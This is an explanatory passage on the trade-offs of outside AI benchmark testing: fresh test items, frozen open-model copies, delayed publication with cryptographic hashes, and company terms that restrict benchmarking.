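Fresh items avoid the problem for a while, because a model cannot have memorised a question that someone wrote after its training ended. Outsiders can inspect the items as soon as the test is over. However, results are harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on the January questions and its successor scores 75% on the June questions, the June set may have been easier. Running both models on both sets would help, but the older model must still be available, and the newer one may have trained on the January questions. Writing new items quickly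 also leaves less time to find faults in them.

Researchers can avoid drift by downloading an open model and keeping a copy. This is the best option for outside checking, because anyone with the same weights and software can repeat the test. The copy has to run on hardware the researcher controls, or on a service that can prove what it is running, since most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues detected were in hosted versions of open models. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that she is using the same one. But a frozen copy may already be contaminated, and results from it may not apply to the closed models that many people use.

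Delaying publication keeps the test questions and results out of the next round of training. But other researchers cannot check the claim until the details appear, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model. Meanwhile, users remain unaware of a fault that might affect them. A researcher can reduce the problem of delayed checking by immediately publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the test file. When she releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that she has not altered the questions, though this does not show whether the questions were good.

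Legal terms can hinder outside checks even when a test is public and the model is available. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that either restricted benchmarking or could discourage it by forbidding certain competitive uses. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. They also recommend regularly changing test items and giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, though they expect companies to find ways to optimise for those tests too.
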